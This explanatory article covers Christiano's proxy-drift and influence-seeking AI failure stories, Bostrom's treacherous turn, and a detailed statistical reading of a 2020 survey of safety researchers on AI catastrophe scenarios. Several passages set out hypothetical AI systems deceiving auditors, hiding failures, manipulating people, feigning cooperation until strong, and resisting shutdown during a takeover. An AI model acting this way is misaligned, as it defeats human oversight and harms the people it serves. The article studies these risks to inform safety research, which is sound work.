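# How likely AI safety researchers think a catastrophe from proxy optimization alone would be

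## Two stories of how AI could go permanently wrong

Proxy drift is a scenario in which humanity loses control of its future without any artificial intelligence (AI) system rebelling. People hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured targets, and society gradually moves toward those targets and away from what people wanted, until nobody can steer it back. Better-known accounts of AI catastrophe involve a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Researchers in AI safety, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, and in AI governance, who study the laws and institutions around AI, take both stories seriously. They disagree about how much weight each deserves.

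Either story can end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which distinguishes such outcomes from disasters that humanity could recover from, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. A future in which billions of people live in comfort can still count as an existential catastrophe if they have permanently lost any say over where civilization goes and that loss is large enough.

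A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a 5% credence in an AI catastrophe thinks it is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of twenty.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they actually want. For example, the number of crimes reported to the police is a proxy for the number that occur, which nobody can count.

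Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops tracking its target once somebody optimizes it hard. For example, a police chief whose promotion depends on fewer burglary reports can prevent burglaries or make them tedious to report, and the second option becomes more tempting as the pressure to reduce reports grows.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways the link between a proxy and its goal can break, which reported crime can illustrate. First, a proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the district with the fewest reports partly selects for error, such as residents who seldom call the police. Second, the usual relationship may fail at extreme values. A district with no reports at all, for example, probably has a broken telephone line. Third, the police chief may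 change the number directly by deleting reports. Fourth, officers may try to advance their own careers by discouraging victims from filing reports.

The damage from optimizing a proxy depends partly on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. A district ten points better than average on the proxy is then, on average, five points better on the goal, so selecting on the proxy still helps. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of AI optimization, covers cases in which the proxy and the goal occasionally disagree by enormous amounts. As those rare disagreements grow relative to the variation in the goal, extra optimization first becomes useless and then makes the expected result worse. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the importance of all these effects depends on how powerfully the proxy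 is optimized, which is why they single out AI.

Small versions of this problem already occur when companies train AI models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that developers cannot train a model directly on what they want, so they reward it according to human ratings, labels from other AI models or automatic checks. Early in training, high rewards go with real quality. Later the two can diverge, usually producing a model whose answers look good to evaluators but don't do what the developers intended. This is evidence that optimizing a proxy can go wrong within a single model. The claim that the same gap could cause a catastrophe for a whole civilization is much larger, and it also requires an explanation of the role institutions would play.

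### Part 1: society gets what it can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told such a story in *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. He offered a two-part account to replace the stereotyped picture of a malicious machine that quickly overpowers everyone, which he thought was probably wrong. Both parts describe what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. The first part describes proxy drift.

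Christiano's argument starts from the limits of trial and error. Anyone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work, because the results come soon and are easy to read. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no result arrives in time to learn from. The helper has to understand the question. Christiano lists similar pairs, such as reducing reported crime versus actually preventing crime.

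Machine learning builds software by adjusting it automatically until it scores well. This is trial and error on a vast scale, so it widens the advantage that easily measured goals already had. A commenter on the post, Tobias Baumann, asked why AI should make this any worse, since human organizations chase convenient targets too and a generally intelligent system should be able to handle inconvenient ones. Christiano replied that "machine learning" largely refers to techniques of the form "try a bunch of things and do more of what works". He conceded that AI doesn't have to favor easily measured goals, but he thought this was the most likely problem. If AI turns out to be as good at helping people understand their situation as it is at hitting targets, the mechanism behind Part 1 would be missing.

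If it does not, companies use AI to raise profits, legislators use it to look responsive, and police forces use it to reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security. At first the results are good. A policing system that sends patrols to the right streets, for example, lowers reported crime by reducing actual crime. Eventually the easy improvements run out, and optimization produces other ways to improve the measures. In Christiano's account, law enforcement ends up hiding information about failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens, while companies end up manipulating customers, capturing regulators and stealing. Investors in these companies try to do some good with their profits, but their advisers have become expert at convincing them that they have done so.

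*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, retells the story with a robot policeman built to reduce the crime rate. The robot makes crimes as hard as possible to report, which is a familiar abuse. The post adds a step that makes the abuse last, in which the robot deceives anyone who might close the loophole.

At first, people notice the problem. They improve the proxy, perhaps with anonymous surveys of victims, and forbid the worst tricks. But the system keeps growing more complicated, and the next repair becomes too hard for people to work out unaided. So they give that job to AI as well. The AI that audits the police needs its own measurable target, such as the number of irregularities it finds, and that target can also differ from what people want. Large attempts at reform eventually have to overcome what Christiano describes as the combined optimization of millions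 of systems with simple goals.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he gave a plainer reason why delegation might be irreversible. He compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees who have taken over humans' work. By then people have no other way to get it done, and the employees are strong enough to stop anyone who tries to undo the arrangement.

This can happen without any clear warning. People do get richer for a time, and educated observers can disagree in good faith about whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Voters may sense that something is wrong without knowing what to demand. A state that slows down on its own falls behind its rivals in wealth and arms. In the policing example, the crime statistics are excellent and citizens say they feel safe, but someone whose flat was burgled can't find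 out how many others were. Eventually humans lose any real ability to influence where society goes. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

### Part 2 and the lone superintelligence

Part 2 is about influence-seeking AI systems, which try to gain or keep power because it helps them reach their goals, whatever those are. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well too, since performing well earns it trust and resources. Testing for good behavior may make matters worse, because a careless test rewards whatever is best at seeming harmless. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. He took some comfort from the fact that training changes a system gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right goal before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated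 enough to improve its score. If training does produce influence-seekers, they make themselves useful until society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures. The policing system from the earlier example starts seizing resources and defends itself against attempts to switch it off. Afterwards, humans face powerful systems that they probably cannot remove. Christiano also considered a bloodless version possible, in which generals one day issue an order and nothing happens.

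The older story, which centers on one system, comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A research group tests a promising AI in a closed environment, and the smarter it gets, the better it behaves. Bostrom argues that this is weak evidence of safety, because a system too weak to win has reason to cooperate until it is strong. He called the point where it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". In his example, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and for years it does so by being helpful and earning money. Once it is capable enough, it finds that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. To prevail over the whole world, such a system would need what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to the book, summarizes this as a lead in technology and other resources sufficient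 for complete world domination. A fast enough rise in ability could give one project that lead even with a rival close behind. In a dissent he contributed to the guide, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and he considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | *Superintelligence* story |
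|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Many, across firms and the state | Many, across firms and the state | One, far ahead of all others |
| Their goals | The measurable proxies that people set | Whatever goals training happened to produce, with influence as a means | A final goal that departs from what its makers meant |
| Speed | Gradual | Slow build-up, then rapid collapse | Fast |
| Moment of seizure | None that people would agree on | Usually a cascade of failures, though possibly a quiet loss of command | The treacherous turn |

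The columns separate the two stories more sharply than Christiano did. He wrote that there is no clean line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy, and he described Part 2 as something that can arise suddenly from the world of Part 1. Later readers disagreed over whether the systems in Part 1 also seek influence.

Christiano admitted in the comments that the post was misleading about the speed of Part 1. He expected AI progress to become so rapid that the period of drift could look short to an onlooker, with a machine takeover following perhaps a year or so after things went wrong. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, thought this intermediate state would be unstable anyway, because people who still had fairly well-behaved AI would use it to repair the damage, and people who could no longer repair it would go on to lose nearly everything.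 On either view, proxy drift may be only a temporary stage. A proxy-drift-only scenario, meaning a catastrophe from proxy drift without a takeover by influence-seeking AI, is the rarer and stranger outcome.

### Why the weights matter, and what they are weights of

Preventing the two failures would take different work. The problem in Part 1 is specifying goals, which a test for violence would not detect. Christiano thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by training them to produce results that look acceptable to human judges on video, but he added that the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong. Research on Part 1 would therefore try to help people judge outcomes too complicated for them to assess unaided. His point about states that slow down alone suggests that a policy of restraint would have to be international.

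Somebody more worried about Part 2 would study how influence-seeking arises in training and how to detect it in a system that has a strong incentive to hide it. Christiano also mentioned a large effort to reduce dependence on brittle machines, but warned that it might be very expensive. Somebody worried about a single dangerous system would focus on the few laboratories that might build it and on what they do beforehand. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom stressed that humans get to make the first move. Governments might watch the leading projects, although Grace, summarizing his argument, notes that a small project designed for secrecy could be hard to trace.

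Setting priorities is hard without some idea of how likely each disaster is. Probability alone does not determine where effort should go, though, since a likely disaster with no known remedy may deserve less money than an unlikely one with a cheap remedy.

Such a view can take two forms that are easy to confuse. One is the probability that proxy drift will cause an existential catastrophe. The other is its conditional share: the probability that proxy drift was the cause, supposing that an existential catastrophe due to AI has occurred. To get from the share to the probability, one multiplies by the probability of an AI catastrophe of any kind. Take two imaginary researchers who agree on the share:

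- Anna: 4% chance of an AI catastrophe × 25% share for proxy drift = 1% chance of catastrophe from proxy drift.
- Ben: 40% chance of an AI catastrophe × 25% share for proxy drift = 10% chance of catastrophe from proxy drift.

Proxy drift's share of the risk can also rise without proxy drift becoming more likely, as it would if engineers found a reliable way to prevent takeovers. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked for shares conditional on a catastrophe when they surveyed AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020.

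## What the 2020 survey asked and which futures its wording counted

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) set out to learn which AI catastrophe scenarios the people closest to the subject found likely. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had described the original scenarios. By 2020 critics had found flaws in these and several researchers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts that were less detailed than a book and not peer reviewed. Clarke and his coauthors gave two reasons for asking experts about the scenarios. The first was that analyzing one properly takes a long time, so researchers need some idea of which to start with. The second was that leading researchers influence what everyone else in the field believes, so the full range of their views should be public.

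### The people and the questionnaire

The online survey went to 135 researchers, and 75 (56%) replied. Some worked at university centers, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, and Mila in Montreal. The survey also went to staff at AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Partnership on AI, and Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work. The rest were independent researchers whom these groups recommended.

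The survey was aimed at people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. Earlier surveys had mostly polled AI experts in general, but Astral Codex Ten pointed out that these respondents had made a career of worrying about the dangers. They are a good group to ask how AI might go wrong, but their answers are a poor guide to whether AI researchers in general expect it to.

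The sample had gaps even within AI safety. The survey did not go to OpenAI or DeepMind, two of the companies building the most advanced systems. Of the 43 respondents who named an employer, only one worked at MIRI, whose staff gave far higher estimates of AI risk than other groups in a survey the following year. Yudkowsky also works at MIRI, so more responses from its staff might have increased the weight on the lone superintelligence scenario relative to the others.

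Three of the questions asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI: at any time, within 50 years, and in a world where people from effective altruism and related movements did no further work on AI safety or governance. For the conditional shares, respondents supposed that such a catastrophe had occurred and estimated the probability of five named scenarios and a sixth option, "other scenarios". They chose each answer from a list, because people tend to reason badly about very small probabilities when they have to supply the number themselves. They also rated their certainty from 0, for random answers, to 6, for the kind of certainty one has about a fair die.

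Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee who ran the following year's survey, objected to the answer options for the overall probability. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which he thought gave respondents the impression that low answers were normal. In a comment on Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a respondent to the 2020 survey recalled feeling a little uneasy about giving genuine probabilities. Both points apply mainly to estimates of the total risk, because a respondent can understate that and still give an honest opinion about its most likely cause.

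The authors also asked respondents not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, as Clarke mentioned in a comment under the authors' summary. This rule keeps out the least informed guesses, but it may also bias the shares. In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021), Clarke warned against setting the bar for expertise too high, because people who have thought about a scenario at length are likely to take it more seriously. If respondents followed the rule, the Part 1 figure comes only from people who had thought about Part 1 for at least an hour.

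### What counted as a catastrophe due to AI

The authors took their definition of existential catastrophe from Bostrom, and they counted a catastrophe as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The definition expressly covered three kinds of case:

- AI directly causes the catastrophe.
- AI is a significant risk factor, and no catastrophe would have occurred without it.
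- Humanity survives, but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

The survey's definition can cover proxy drift because it includes the case in which humanity survives. A definition limited to extinction would leave out most of Christiano's story. One of the survey's authors later thought some respondents might have read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction" anyway, since people often skip clarifications. Anyone who did would have had little reason to give Part 1 any weight.

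The same case also covers futures that have nothing to do with proxies. For example, governments might ban advanced AI forever out of fear, and humanity might then never cure the diseases or settle the planets that it could have with AI's help. That loss would be permanent, and it arguably counts as a suboptimal use of AI.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that the definition technically covers even stranger cases, such as a nuclear war that destroys civilization in 2050, before anyone has built artificial general intelligence. If a well-behaved AI could have prevented the war, then developing AI differently would have avoided the catastrophe, so it is "due to AI". The authors replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so clearly in the instructions. Their best guess was that few participants had thought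 of them and that the results had probably not suffered much. But Daniel Filan, a researcher who hosts the AXRP podcast and had taken the survey, remembered being unsure whether to include those catastrophes. The authors conceded that his comment showed the problem was not irrelevant.

Filan's doubt matters because it concerns the total of which each scenario is a share. Suppose a respondent imagines 1,000 possible futures. In 100 of them AI that people have built brings about a catastrophe, and in 20 of those 100 the cause is proxy drift. In another 100, humanity perishes for lack of an AI that could have saved it. The share of proxy drift then depends on whether the respondent includes the second hundred:

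- Without them: 20 ÷ 100 = 20%.
- With them: 20 ÷ 200 = 10%.

The respondent's opinion of proxy drift is the same in both calculations. The extra catastrophes would mostly belong under "other scenarios", because even the war option covered only catastrophes that developments in AI had made possible.

Another commenter called the definition a bad conflation because it combines the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little. One danger might call for shutting down AI research and the other for funding it, so nobody could use a combined figure to decide what to do. The authors answered that humanity could have avoided either kind of catastrophe by deciding differently about AI, and that they wanted to learn what people thought would go wrong, not what to do about it. That is a fair defense of the survey's purpose, but it doesn't solve Filan's problem, because two researchers who agree about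 every possible future can still report different shares if they draw the boundary in different places.

### The six options

The authors picked the five named scenarios because earlier discussions of AI risk had featured them most prominently. Three came from the stories by Bostrom and Christiano. For the war and misuse options, they referred respondents to writings by Allan Dafoe and Holden Karnofsky. Condensed, the descriptions were these:

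| Option | What happens | How much people lose | Cases it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world | The future contains very little of what people value | None named |
| Part 2 | Training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Extinction, or permanent loss of all influence over the future | None named |
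| Part 1 | AIs pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about | Permanent loss of some influence over the future | Cases where "Superintelligence" or Part 2 also occurs |
| War | People fight a war that AI has made worse, and their deliberate actions are the immediate cause | An existential catastrophe | None named |
| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI | An existential catastrophe | Misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI |
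| Other | Anything else | Not stated | None named |

Three of these names belong to well-known texts, which may have affected how respondents read them. Clarke and colleagues came to think that "Superintelligence" was probably a mistake as a label, since Bostrom's book describes many scenarios and theirs was only the one most people remember. Similarly, a respondent to Part 1 who knew Christiano's post well might have answered with the whole post in mind, including its remark that proxy drift shades into takeover, and paid less attention to the sentence in the survey.

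### Drift that ends in takeover

That sentence ends with the exclusion in the last column of the table. If AI systems pursue easily measured goals for decades and influence-seeking AI systems then seize control, the catastrophe does not count toward Part 1. Neither takeover option has a matching exclusion for cases that began with proxy drift, so a catastrophe that fits both stories counts only as a takeover.

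This makes the Part 1 figure hard to interpret as a measure of how much researchers worry about proxies. Take two imaginary respondents, Clara and David, and let each describe 100 AI catastrophes:

| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy drift without takeover | 10 | 10 |
| Proxy drift followed by takeover | 40 | 0 |
| Takeover without proxy drift | 10 | 50 |
| Everything else | 40 | 40 |
| **Answer for Part 1** | **10%** | **10%** |

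Clara thinks proxy drift plays a part in half of all AI catastrophes, while David thinks it plays a part in one out of ten. They still give the same answer for Part 1, and also for Part 2 if the takeovers they imagine are all of the Part 2 kind. In general, the share of catastrophes that involve proxy drift equals the Part 1 share plus the share in which drift and takeover both occur, and the authors did not ask for the second share.

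Christiano's account shows how large the missing part could be. He expected takeover to follow soon after proxy drift, so someone who fully accepted his account would have to put most of the probability under Part 2, and could give Part 1 a very low figure while agreeing with all of it.

The exclusion helps anyone who wants to know how likely proxy drift is to ruin the future by itself, because a question about "misaligned AI" in general could not isolate that scenario. But the figure can mislead someone who uses it to decide what to work on. If Clara is right, research that prevented proxy drift might also prevent many of the takeovers, which the Part 1 figure leaves out. Popular accounts make this mistake easier. Astral Codex Ten introduced the option to its readers as "Goodharting ourselves to death" and did not mention the exclusion.

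The survey's wording also excluded cases where a takeover "also" occurs, without specifying when or why the takeover happens. Suppose people have irreversibly lost control of their institutions by 2060, and an influence-seeking system removes the last human officials in 2160. The takeover changes little because drift has already done the damage, but the wording, taken literally, still excludes this case from Part 1. Clarke returned to the general difficulty in *Lessons learned*, where he contrasted the vague "X happened because of Y" with the more precise "X would not have occurred unless Y had". Under the more precise wording, a takeover would count only if it had made the difference, so the 2160 case would stay in Part 1.

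### Some influence and all influence

The options also differ in severity. Part 2 requires that humans die out or lose "all influence over the future", while Part 1 requires only that they lose "some". Christiano's own version of Part 1 is harsher, since humans end up without any real ability to steer society.

It is unclear whether losing all influence counts as losing some influence. Logically it does, but in ordinary speech, someone who says he lost some of his savings still has the rest. A respondent who read "some" in the ordinary way might have looked for another scenario to cover a future in which proxies leave people with no influence. Part 2 would be tempting because it mentions losing all influence, although it also requires AI systems that seek influence.

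The condition at the start of the question should have ruled out milder losses of influence. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe had occurred, so only a drastic loss could count. But they had to remember this while reading a description that set a much lower bar.

A more basic mismatch is that the "Superintelligence" description concerns how much value the future contains, while both parts of Christiano's story concern how much influence humans have over it. The two usually go together, but AI systems might take every important decision and happen to run the world well, with long lives, good music and no wars. Whether that future is an existential catastrophe depends on how much it matters that humans themselves are in charge. Respondents had to decide this for themselves, and those who care most about human control would tend to count more Part 1 futures as catastrophes.

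Clarke later gave an example of a stricter standard, a reduction of at least 10% in the value of the future. Respondents would then know which futures to count, although many people would hesitate to call a future 90% as good as the best one a catastrophe. He didn't think sharper definitions would have solved the survey's problems. He wrote in *Lessons learned* that, for many of its concepts, nobody had yet divided up the possibilities in a way that the vast majority of participants would accept.

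### Four futures

A few invented cases show how the wording works. In the simplest, police forces, companies and ministries run on AI systems that optimize crime reports, profits and approval ratings. People are healthy and rich, and no AI system ever seizes power, but after a century nobody understands how the systems reach their decisions or can change them. If this world falls drastically short of what humanity could have had, it is an existential catastrophe in which humanity survives, and it fits well under the Part 1 option.

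Now suppose the same world lasts only five years. A cyberattack cuts the power, and the policing system and thousands of others stop taking orders and start defending themselves. This belongs under Part 2, even if people lost only because years of drift had left them unable to run anything without the machines. If instead a single system seizes control after needing twenty years to become capable of it, the case fits neither takeover option, because "Superintelligence" requires a quick rise and Part 2 requires several AIs. Read literally, the exclusion in Part 1 then doesn't apply, so the case could count under Part 1. Most respondents would probably still have called it a takeover and chosen the nearest option or "other scenarios".

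War is harder to classify. For example, two rival governments might rely on AI advisers that earn high ratings when few border incidents are reported. The advisers learn to keep incidents out of the reports, so each government believes the border is quiet while soldiers on both sides are shooting at each other. When one government finds out, it assumes the worst and launches its nuclear weapons. The war option applies because humans deliberately launched the weapons and would not have done so without the AI advisers. Part 1 also applies because AIs pursued an easily measured goal and humanity permanently lost its influence over the future. Part 1 excludes the two takeover scenarios but not war, so no rule decides which option to use. A respondent could choose either option, divide the case between them, or count it under both.

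Misuse raises a similar problem. The companies in Christiano's scenario end up manipulating their customers. This looks like intentional misuse if the executives know and approve, but like Part 1 if the AI systems found the method by themselves and the executives see only the rising profits. Many real cases would fall in between, with executives who suspect the manipulation but choose not to ask about it.

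In the mildest future, AI systems permanently take over one part of life. For example, schools teach whatever raises test scores, and no parent or minister can change the curriculum. People still govern everything else, and the future is slightly worse than it could have been. This closely fits the Part 1 description, since AIs have pursued an easily measured goal and people have permanently lost some influence. But nothing drastic has happened, so it isn't an existential catastrophe and should receive no share. A respondent who forgot that the question assumed an existential catastrophe would give Part 1 too much. Excluding such mild futures has the opposite effect, keeping the Part 1 figure below the full contribution of proxy drift. We can't tell from the wording alone which effect was larger.

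### What the authors conceded

Clarke and colleagues knew about the overlaps before they sent out the survey. They had tested the questionnaire in about ten calls, in each of which a volunteer filled it in while thinking aloud. Several times, one volunteer suggested a change and the next suggested changing it back. In *Lessons learned*, Clarke gives the example of whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive, so that no catastrophe could fall under more than one. The final version made only some pairs of scenarios mutually exclusive.

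Several respondents then pointed out that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive, and Clarke agreed. He suspected that even people who were happy with the categories had understood them differently, for example about which details of a story had to come true. The answers alone could not have shown this, because two respondents with different scenarios in mind each just give a number, and an average treats both numbers as answers to the same question.

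The authors also compiled a document on the survey's limitations. When they referred readers to it under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, they singled out the mutual exclusivity of the scenarios. The document also discusses the lack of preregistration, which means recording the analysis plan before the data arrive. Clarke thought this was a reason for somewhat more skepticism about the conclusions, though less so for a plain report of respondents' answers. In the comments, the authors advised treating the results cautiously, as a rough indication of which scenarios people find most plausible.

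Two years later a reader, Maxime Riché, tried to use the results to compare the importance of different research fields, matching each scenario with a field that might prevent it. Clarke replied on the EA Forum that he doubted the results could support such a comparison, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one field could reduce several risks. Better cooperation between states, for instance, might make both war and misaligned AI less likely. Riché answered that the overlap between the AI-driven scenarios and the human-driven ones, war and misuse, did not seem large. He may be right, but for proxy drift the most important overlap is with takeover, which is also AI-driven.

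Clarke's preferred remedy was to ask more open questions, such as one asking respondents to assume an AI catastrophe and describe its major causes. A researcher could then answer that proxy drift came first and takeover followed, which none of the six options allowed. He also thought the team should have considered interviews more seriously, since an interviewer can check that both people mean the same thing and can fix a bad question during the conversation. A commenter from the survey team at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, agreed about the benefits but warned that open questions tire and annoy people, some of whom then skip questions or give up. The commenter suggested doing interviews as separate studies instead, either before the survey to work out what to ask or after it to explore the answers.

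## What the 75 respondents answered

Supposing that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, respondents gave an average probability of 18% that proxy drift had caused it without a takeover (Part 1). None of the other named scenarios had a higher average, but all were close to 18%.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the only released version of the results, is abbreviated and gives ranges for the five named scenarios. A researcher with access to a preprint of the full paper later quoted its separate averages in an online comment.

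| Scenario | Mean share | Median share |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 (proxy drift without takeover) | 18% | 10–12.5% |
| Part 2 (several influence-seeking AIs) | 16% | 10–12.5% |
| "Superintelligence" (one hostile AI) | 16% | 10–12.5% |
| War and misuse | 26% for the two together | 10–12.5% each |
| Other scenarios | 25% | 20% |

The authors gave one range for all five named medians, so the median for Part 1 could be anywhere from 10% to 12.5%.

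### Drift compared with takeover

Respondents gave proxy drift (Part 1) a weight of 18%, about the same as each of the two scenarios with influence-seeking AI. Part 2 and the lone superintelligence got 16% each, so drift got about half as much as their combined 32%. Part 1 excluded cases in which a takeover also occurs, so the 32% includes any takeovers that began with drift.

The authors instead treated "Superintelligence", Part 1 and Part 2 as three versions of one worry, that powerful misaligned AI systems take control of the future. The median respondent gave the three a combined 50%, and the authors concluded that this worry was still common but far from the only one. The 50% includes proxy drift as well as takeover by influence-seeking AI. Without drift, the average for takeover is about 32%.

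"Other scenarios" had the highest median and mean of the six options. Some respondents described their scenarios, most of which had no public write-up. The rest had been studied less than the five named scenarios. At least a few were explicit variations on Part 1, Part 2 or "Superintelligence", so those three stories and variations on them account for somewhat more than 50% of the risk. The total would reach 75% only if every "other" answer were such a variation, and it is probably much nearer to 50%. Some of the risk above 50% may come from proxy drift, in which case the 18% figure is slightly too low.

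### Why the figures do not add up to 100

The combined 26% for war and misuse conflicts with the published summary. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports a mean between 15% and 18% for every named scenario. At those values, war and misuse would total at least 30%, and all six means would total at least 105%.

The most likely explanation is that some respondents skipped scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour. Each mean then covers a slightly different group, so the means can total more than 100%. Suppose one person splits the risk evenly between drift and war, while another gives drift 100% and leaves war blank. The mean is 75% for drift and 50% for war, which has only one answer, so the two total 125%.

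The 26% may have been calculated by subtraction. The preprint put the average combined share of the three AI-driven stories at 49%, and taking that and the 25% for "other scenarios" from 100% leaves 26%. This matters little for proxy drift, because scaling the six means down to a total of 100% would leave Part 1 with 16% or 17% and reduce the takeover stories in the same proportion.

The medians total further from 100%, and below it rather than above. Five medians between 10% and 12.5%, plus 20% for "other scenarios", total between 70% and 82.5%. This would happen even if every respondent had answered every question and their answers had totaled exactly 100%.

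Suppose three researchers divide 100% among drift, takeover and war, and each thinks a different scenario is most likely. Each gives that scenario 80% and the other two 10% each. Every scenario then has answers of 10%, 10% and 80%, so its median is 10% and its mean is about 33%. The means total 100%, but the medians total only 30% because a median doesn't depend on how far the highest answer is above it.

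The survey's answers were similarly distributed, with many low numbers and a few very high ones. This is why Part 1 could have a mean of 18% while its median was at most 12.5%. It also explains how the median for the three AI-driven stories combined could be 50% when their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%. People who gave one of the three a low number often gave another a high one.

So it can be accurate to say either that researchers give proxy drift about 10% or that they give it 18%. The 10% figure describes a typical respondent, and the 18% figure is better for comparing scenarios as parts of a whole. A commenter on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* added the six medians to a public database of existential risk estimates. Anyone who uses them as a single forecast has to account for the missing 17.5 to 30 points.

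### How far apart the respondents were

The authors considered disagreement their main result. One of their several measures of it was the interquartile range, which is the distance between the lowest and highest answers for a scenario after removing the bottom quarter and the top quarter. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, a range of 15 points. Across the six options, the ranges were between 15 and 31 points.

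The published results do not include a separate range for Part 1, but other figures set some limits. Its median was at most 12.5%, so at least half of those who answered gave it 12.5% or less. Its interquartile range was at least 15 points, and no answer can be below zero, so at least a quarter gave it 15% or more. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, so at least one thought that an AI catastrophe, if it came, would most likely be proxy drift without a takeover.

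Another measure, the mean absolute deviation, is the average distance between the individual answers and their mean. It was 13 points for "Superintelligence" and ranged from 9 to 18 points across the six options. For example, if half of the respondents had answered 3% and the other half 29%, the mean would be 16% and the deviation 13 points.

To help readers judge these numbers, the authors imagined the most divided field possible, with six equal camps that each give one option 100% and the other five nothing. Take any one option:

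- The mean is 1/6, or about 17%.
- One sixth of the respondents answered 100%, which is 5/6 away from the mean.
- Five sixths answered 0%, which is 1/6 away from the mean.
- The mean absolute deviation is 1/6 × 5/6 + 5/6 × 1/6 = 2 × 1/6 × 5/6, or about 28 points.

The deviation would be zero if everyone agreed. The survey's deviations of 9 to 18 points are between a third and two thirds of what they would be if respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different option. The deviation for "Superintelligence" is a little under half. This comparison slightly overstates disagreement about options with a higher mean, because their deviations can be larger. For a mean of *m*, the largest possible deviation is 2 × *m* × (1 − *m*), which is 37.5 points for "other scenarios", with its mean of 25%.

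Similar averages for all the scenarios could have come about in two very different ways. Every researcher might have found all the scenarios about equally likely, or researchers with strong preferences might have canceled each other out. The authors counted how many scenarios each respondent considered unlikely:

| Share given to the scenario | At least one scenario | At least two | At least three |
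|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 96% of respondents | 89% | 64% |
| 5% or less | 77% of respondents | 51% | not reported |

Most of these researchers considered some scenarios more likely than others, but they differed on which. Someone who found all six equally likely would give each about 17% and would not appear in this table. The top row is weak evidence of strong views, since 10% is not far below 17%. For example, a respondent who gave three options 10% each and the others 20%, 25% and 25% would count toward all three figures in that row without having a strong view about any option. The lower row is better evidence, because half of the respondents gave at least two scenarios no more than 5%, which is less than a third of an equal share.

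The respondents had little confidence in these estimates, however. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (certainty), so at least half of those who gave a rating were closer to random than to certain. People with so little confidence can change their estimates a lot after one good argument. A respondent who gave 5% for Part 1 and another who gave 30% might not have disagreed very much if they had talked.

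The answers also vary too much for the exact ranking of the scenarios to be reliable. The standard error estimates how much an average would vary by chance if similar researchers had answered instead. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, and the standard deviation is never smaller than the mean absolute deviation. With mean absolute deviations of 9 to 18 points and 75 answers, the standard error is at least 1 to 2 points, so a lead of 18% over 16% could easily be due to chance. The 14-point gap between drift and the two takeover scenarios combined is much harder to explain by chance, although this calculation doesn't account for the 60 researchers who received the survey but didn't reply.

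Respondents' answers about one scenario were only weakly related to their answers about another. Rob Bensinger asked about this under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, and Clarke replied with the correlations between each pair of scenarios, all of them weak on a scale from −1 to 1. The answers therefore show little sign of a divide between researchers who fear misaligned AI in all its forms and researchers who fear what people will do with AI. With such a divide, respondents who gave Part 2 a high share would have tended to give "Superintelligence" a high share as well.

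Some of these correlations should have been negative simply because the six shares have to total 100, so a high number for one leaves less for the others. If all six varied equally, the average correlation would be −0.2 even if the respondents' opinions had no other pattern. Weak correlations therefore count against a simple division into two schools. They also suggest that knowing how much a researcher worries about one half of Christiano's post doesn't help much in predicting how much they worry about the other half. Clarke cautioned that the correlations might have been stronger without the one-hour rule.

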